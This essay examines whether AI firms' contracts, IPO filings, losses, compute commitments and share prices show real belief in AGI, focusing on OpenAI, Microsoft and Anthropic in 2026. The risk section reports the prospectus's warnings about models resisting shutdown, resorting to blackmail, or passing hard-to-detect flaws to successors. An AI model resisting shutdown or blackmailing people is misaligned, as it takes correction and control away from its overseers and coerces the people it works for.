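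This test has little to do with what most people mean by AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from a very good search engine, while a system that matched people at everything might earn nothing if rivals offered the same thing for free. Still, accountants can measure profits, which nobody can do for general intelligence. The test also referred to what the systems were *able* to generate, so the two companies could have argued about whether it had been met long before the money came in.

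In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel did so. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The requirement protected Microsoft because OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI early.

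On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced these terms with fixed dates, before the panel ever had to make a decision. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to it continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap (Microsoft, 2026). Willison read the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

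Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era about four months later. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to dispute it. By September, a declaration had no contractual effect, so nobody had to check it. The new terms also left Brockman free to say what he thought, so the lack of a check doesn't make him insincere. But they removed the best chance of a binding outside verdict on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

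The decision to drop the clause doesn't show whether the two companies thought AGI was near. They would have had less reason to remove it if both had thought AGI was decades away, but they may simply have wanted to plan without depending on an undefined event. Microsoft gives "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new deal. The deal also let OpenAI sell through other cloud providers and ended Microsoft's own payments to OpenAI, so outsiders can't work out what the clause alone was worth.

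### What a company may say before it sells shares

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company generally can't offer shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as a kind of offer. Lawyers call breaking this rule "gun-jumping". After filing, the company can make written offers only through a prospectus or under similar conditions.

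An exception allows a short notice that an offering is planned. Anthropic used it in June to announce that it had confidentially submitted a draft. The notice gives no price, number of shares or predictions.

During a "quiet period," companies can still launch products and talk to customers as usual. Amodei published his call for a slowdown in September and appeared at an event with the head of JPMorgan Chase a few days before Anthropic set its share price. But when a columnist asked about the prospectus, Anthropic declined to comment and cited the quiet-period rules, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

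The rules on false statements are stricter. Investors who sue over an important falsehood in a prospectus don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Even an honest forecast can turn out wrong, and in 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, for example when the forecasts come with meaningful warnings. It excluded forecasts made in connection with an IPO. The usual justification for the exclusion is that a newly listed company has no public record to help investors judge its predictions, and that its owners are tempted to be optimistic when they are selling.

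Companies therefore tend to leave their own financial forecasts out of a prospectus. They include many warnings, because courts may still dismiss a complaint about a prediction if specific warnings accompanied it. They also often write "we believe." The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion.

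A company therefore loses little by including warnings in a prospectus but takes a risk by making confident claims. At a product launch, the reverse is closer to the truth. Huang's "AGI has arrived" was a claim about the present, so the 1995 protection for forecasts wouldn't cover it. But he probably faced little legal risk, because courts usually dismiss complaints about vague corporate optimism, and it would be hard to prove that AGI hadn't arrived when the term has no agreed definition.

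### Powerful AI, super intelligence and self-improvement

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and then amended it several times. The company calls the systems it expects to build "Powerful AI", a phrase Amodei has preferred to AGI since his 2024 essay. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic says such AI "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". It would also work with other AI systems, control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human help.

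Anthropic describes this as still to come. That is only weak evidence against the strongest claims about today's models, because the standard is much higher than most definitions of AGI require. A system as good as an ordinary professional at every kind of office work would not meet it.

Anthropic's original filing used the term "super intelligence" only in the name of a government centre, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*. The amended version uses "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably. Anthropic changed the wording to avoid confusion, not because it had made a breakthrough. In September the US president had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Counting such words in company filings can therefore mislead as a way to measure confidence in AGI.

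Anthropic's statements about recursive self-improvement are more informative. In a close reading of the filing on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that "closing the loop" in this way is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that models could pass their flaws on to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for it to test them properly.

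In an amendment, Anthropic said it may soon reach its internal threshold of "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". It said that no current model had been found to pass the threshold, but that it had sometimes been slow to notice accelerations and might be slow again. It also doesn't currently expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays these details from TechCrunch.

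A claim that something "may soon" happen is nearly impossible to prove false, and the warning also promotes the company, since investors are paying for faster progress. But admitting to having missed earlier accelerations isn't flattering, and METR's study of Anthropic supports the general picture. The filing is decent evidence that the company's leaders take self-improvement seriously as a near-term prospect, though not of how far it will go.

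### Ninety-three pages of risks

CBS News counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing. The filing warns of models that resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, and of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

SpaceX devoted a much smaller share of its prospectus to risks than Anthropic did in its draft. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* compares the main body of each document. Risks take up about 38 of 277 pages (14%) in SpaceX's and about 80 of 261 (31%) in Anthropic's. Anthropic described its business in only 48 pages.

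Long risk sections are normal, as the IPO researcher Jay Ritter told CBS News, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic's share was twice as large as SpaceX's. One reason is probably that SpaceX also sells rocket launches and internet access. Another is that Anthropic's executives had publicly warned about catastrophe for years. Leaving those warnings out of the prospectus would have been legally risky, because any investor could have pointed to the chief executive's essays. The 93 pages therefore add little evidence about the danger, but they show that Anthropic didn't drop the subject when it began addressing investors.

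Mowshowitz was disappointed for the opposite reason. He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling AI as a fairly routine problem, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. Newspapers compared the filing with other prospectuses and found it alarming, while Mowshowitz found it mild by Anthropic's standards.

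The optimistic passages are as sweeping as the warnings. Anthropic believes AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and go further than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet did, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). This is a prediction of transformative AI in almost exactly the usual sense, though Anthropic qualifies it with "we believe" and gives no date.

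SpaceX's prospectus included a $26.5 trillion projection for AI. Anthropic cited the research firm IDC's estimate that AI's total economic impact through 2031 would be $22.5 trillion, and said this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. World output was $118 trillion last year. Spread over five or six years, IDC's figure is 3% to 4% of that each year, which would be a huge effect but not another industrial revolution. Figures like these also describe a whole market or economy, so they don't commit a company to earning any particular share of it.

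### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* attributes most of the loss to a rise in the value of the company's convertible notes.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can swap the loan for ten shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $30, the note is worth $300. Under this accounting treatment, the company records the $200 increase as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The real cost falls on the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company than if it had raised the $100 by selling shares at $30.

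The loss was so large because Anthropic had become much more valuable. According to thezvi, these revaluations accounted for $72.4 billion of the half-year loss, which leaves about $8 billion from other causes. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the nine-month loss had reached $104 billion by the end of September, including about $94.3 billion in the same kind of non-cash charge.

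Operating profit, which excludes these revaluations, is a better guide to the business. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to about $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice. Anthropic needed those chips to serve its customers, so it is fairer to count the $5 billion and describe the business as roughly breaking even while growing very fast.

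Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the IPO, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With that much cash, it wasn't selling shares to survive the next few months. That weakens the first step of the critics' argument in Anthropic's case, at least for now.

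### Nine hundred billion dollars of promises

Anthropic will need the cash to meet its commitments. By 10 November it had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer. Some of the contracts are with its rivals. Anthropic has promised SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion by 2029, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

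Most of Anthropic's large cloud contracts can't be cancelled, so they are better evidence of what its leaders expect than any interview. They fit the theory that AI executives mean what they say, because signing them would be reckless if Amodei privately expected AI to stall.

These payments don't require AGI, however. Some of them run until 2045, and $900.9 billion spread evenly over 19 years is $47 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualised. But the payments aren't spread evenly, and next year's alone exceed that annualised revenue, so Anthropic does need rapid growth soon. If growth stopped, its cash could cover the shortfall for a year or two, but not for a decade.

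### The listings so far

SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share, which valued it at about $1.77 trillion. It raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to buy more shares. It was the first huge listing of the AI boom but a poor test of what investors think about AGI, because so much of its business is rockets and satellites.

Anthropic's stock market listing was the first by a company that mainly builds leading AI models. In early October, investors discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion later that month, after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and some suggested $1.1 trillion in November, after technology shares fell sharply, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

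The October fall is what one would expect if investors had relied more on the story than on the accounts, but demand recovered. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, with orders for nearly seven times the shares available. That valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting existing shares, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares promised to employees. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the IPO and a $26 billion private sale to business partners together raised $107.3 billion, and that the banks' option brought the total to $119.5 billion.

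| Date | Share price | Compared with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 25 November, after the sell-off | $73.85 | −11% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 | +52% |

The low comes from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Swung From $115 to $74 in a Week* (2026), and the record close from *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). The price rose 71% in the nine days between them. No careful estimate of when AGI will arrive changes that much so quickly, so most of the movement must have other causes.

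Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, blames the fall on rising government bond yields, the gap between Anthropic's price and its profits, and its two classes of shares. Anthropic hasn't yet reported quarterly results as a listed company, and finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) attributes the recovery largely to speculation.

The IPO covered 980 million shares, around 7% of those in existence, and having so few available to trade exaggerates price swings. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track indexes will have to buy its shares whatever the price. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

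On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, and its shares rose, so investors at least didn't punish it for slowing down. On 4 December Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each lost about 8% after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, while Anthropic gained 4.1%. If investors had mainly been changing their minds about when AGI would come, all four stocks should have moved in the same direction. Investors seem instead to have been judging which company would get the customers.

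### What insiders have sold

Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 23.6 million shares in the IPO, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. At $83 a share, the sale came to just under $2 billion, only about 1.3% of their holdings, which were worth nearly $150 billion.

The founders don't need those holdings to stay in charge. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. A separate trust elects most of the board. Founders who thought the price was absurd could have sold far more without giving up control, though a big sale might have frightened buyers and spoiled the offering.

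So far this looks more like belief than a rush to sell. Lock-ups stop the founders and the largest shareholders from selling most of their shares for up to a year, and most other holders for up to 180 days, so what they do later will be a better test. The Tech Portal reports that about 3.6 billion shares can come onto the market sooner, and ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day.

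Anthropic would also have raised about $13.6 billion more if it had sold its own shares at the first day's closing price. Banks usually price IPOs a little low to please their clients, so this doesn't prove modesty, but it fits badly with the idea that the company was trying to get as much money as possible from the public.

### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI hasn't listed. Altman called a 2026 listing "ill-advised" because of concern about AI safety, KJZZ reports, and the company now expects to go public in 2027 at the earliest. Waiting would be strange if talk of AGI were hype that OpenAI had to sell before investors lost interest. But OpenAI can still raise money privately, and it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment.

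The delay may have a less flattering reason. According to a Reuters source, OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by year-end. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* cites a Wall Street Journal report that it was still around $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal target. These figures are leaks and may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are right, revenue was flat in the second and third months after "Welcome to the AGI era".

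This shows that a company can announce AGI and then miss its sales target, which Altman would presumably say supports his view that a declaration means nothing. It doesn't show that Astra isn't AGI, because OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models and Anthropic was winning customers, either of which could help explain the miss.

### Does Anthropic's price need AGI?

A rough calculation shows what buyers at the offer price were counting on. The assumptions are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose investors want to earn 10% a year for five years, and that by then Anthropic keeps 25% of its revenue as profit and its shares trade at 25 times yearly profit. Then:

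revenue needed = value today × 1.10⁵ ÷ (25 × 0.25)

The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised revenue of $68 billion. In five years, the company has to be worth $2.42 trillion, which requires a profit of about $97 billion and revenue of about $387 billion. Revenue would have to grow 42% a year to reach that level.

| Change to the assumptions | Revenue needed in five years | Growth per year |
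|---|---|---|
| None | $387 billion | 42% |
| Count only existing shares ($1.1 trillion) | $283 billion | 33% |
| Profit margin of 35% | $276 billion | 32% |
| Profit margin of 15% | $644 billion | 57% |
| Investors want 15% a year | $483 billion | 48% |
| Margin of 15% and shares at 15 times profit | $1.07 trillion | 74% |
| Start from the price on 4 December ($2.28 trillion) | $587 billion | 54% |

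The calculation leaves out Anthropic's cash, which would lower the growth the company needs, and the new shares it will issue to staff, which would raise that growth.

Few companies of this size have grown by 42% a year for five years. Apple grew by about 29% a year from 2010 to 2015, as the iPhone spread worldwide, and Amazon by about 24% a year from 2012 to 2017. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $18 billion in late 2023 to $115.8 billion three years later, faster than anything in the table. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second.

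Anthropic could also take in $387 billion a year, about 0.3% of world output, without building AI that can do everything. Suppose employers worldwide pay $60 trillion a year in wages, and AI does 5% of that work at a third of the cost. AI companies would then take in $1 trillion a year, and Anthropic would need about 39% of it. Few people would call AI that does 5% of the world's paid work AGI.

So Anthropic needs extraordinary growth to justify the offer price, but not AGI. It also needs models much more reliable than those of late 2026, which still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees, and competitors must not drive prices down. In the case with low margins and a low final price, however, Anthropic would need more revenue than any company has ever had, and it is hard to see how it could earn that without something close to AGI.

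Even so, the price doesn't show what buyers believe. Suppose they see a 10% chance that Anthropic will be worth $10 trillion in five years because it has built AGI. They could pay $1.5 trillion even if they expected growth of only 30% a year otherwise. A buyer who gives AGI no chance and expects 42% annual growth would pay the same price.
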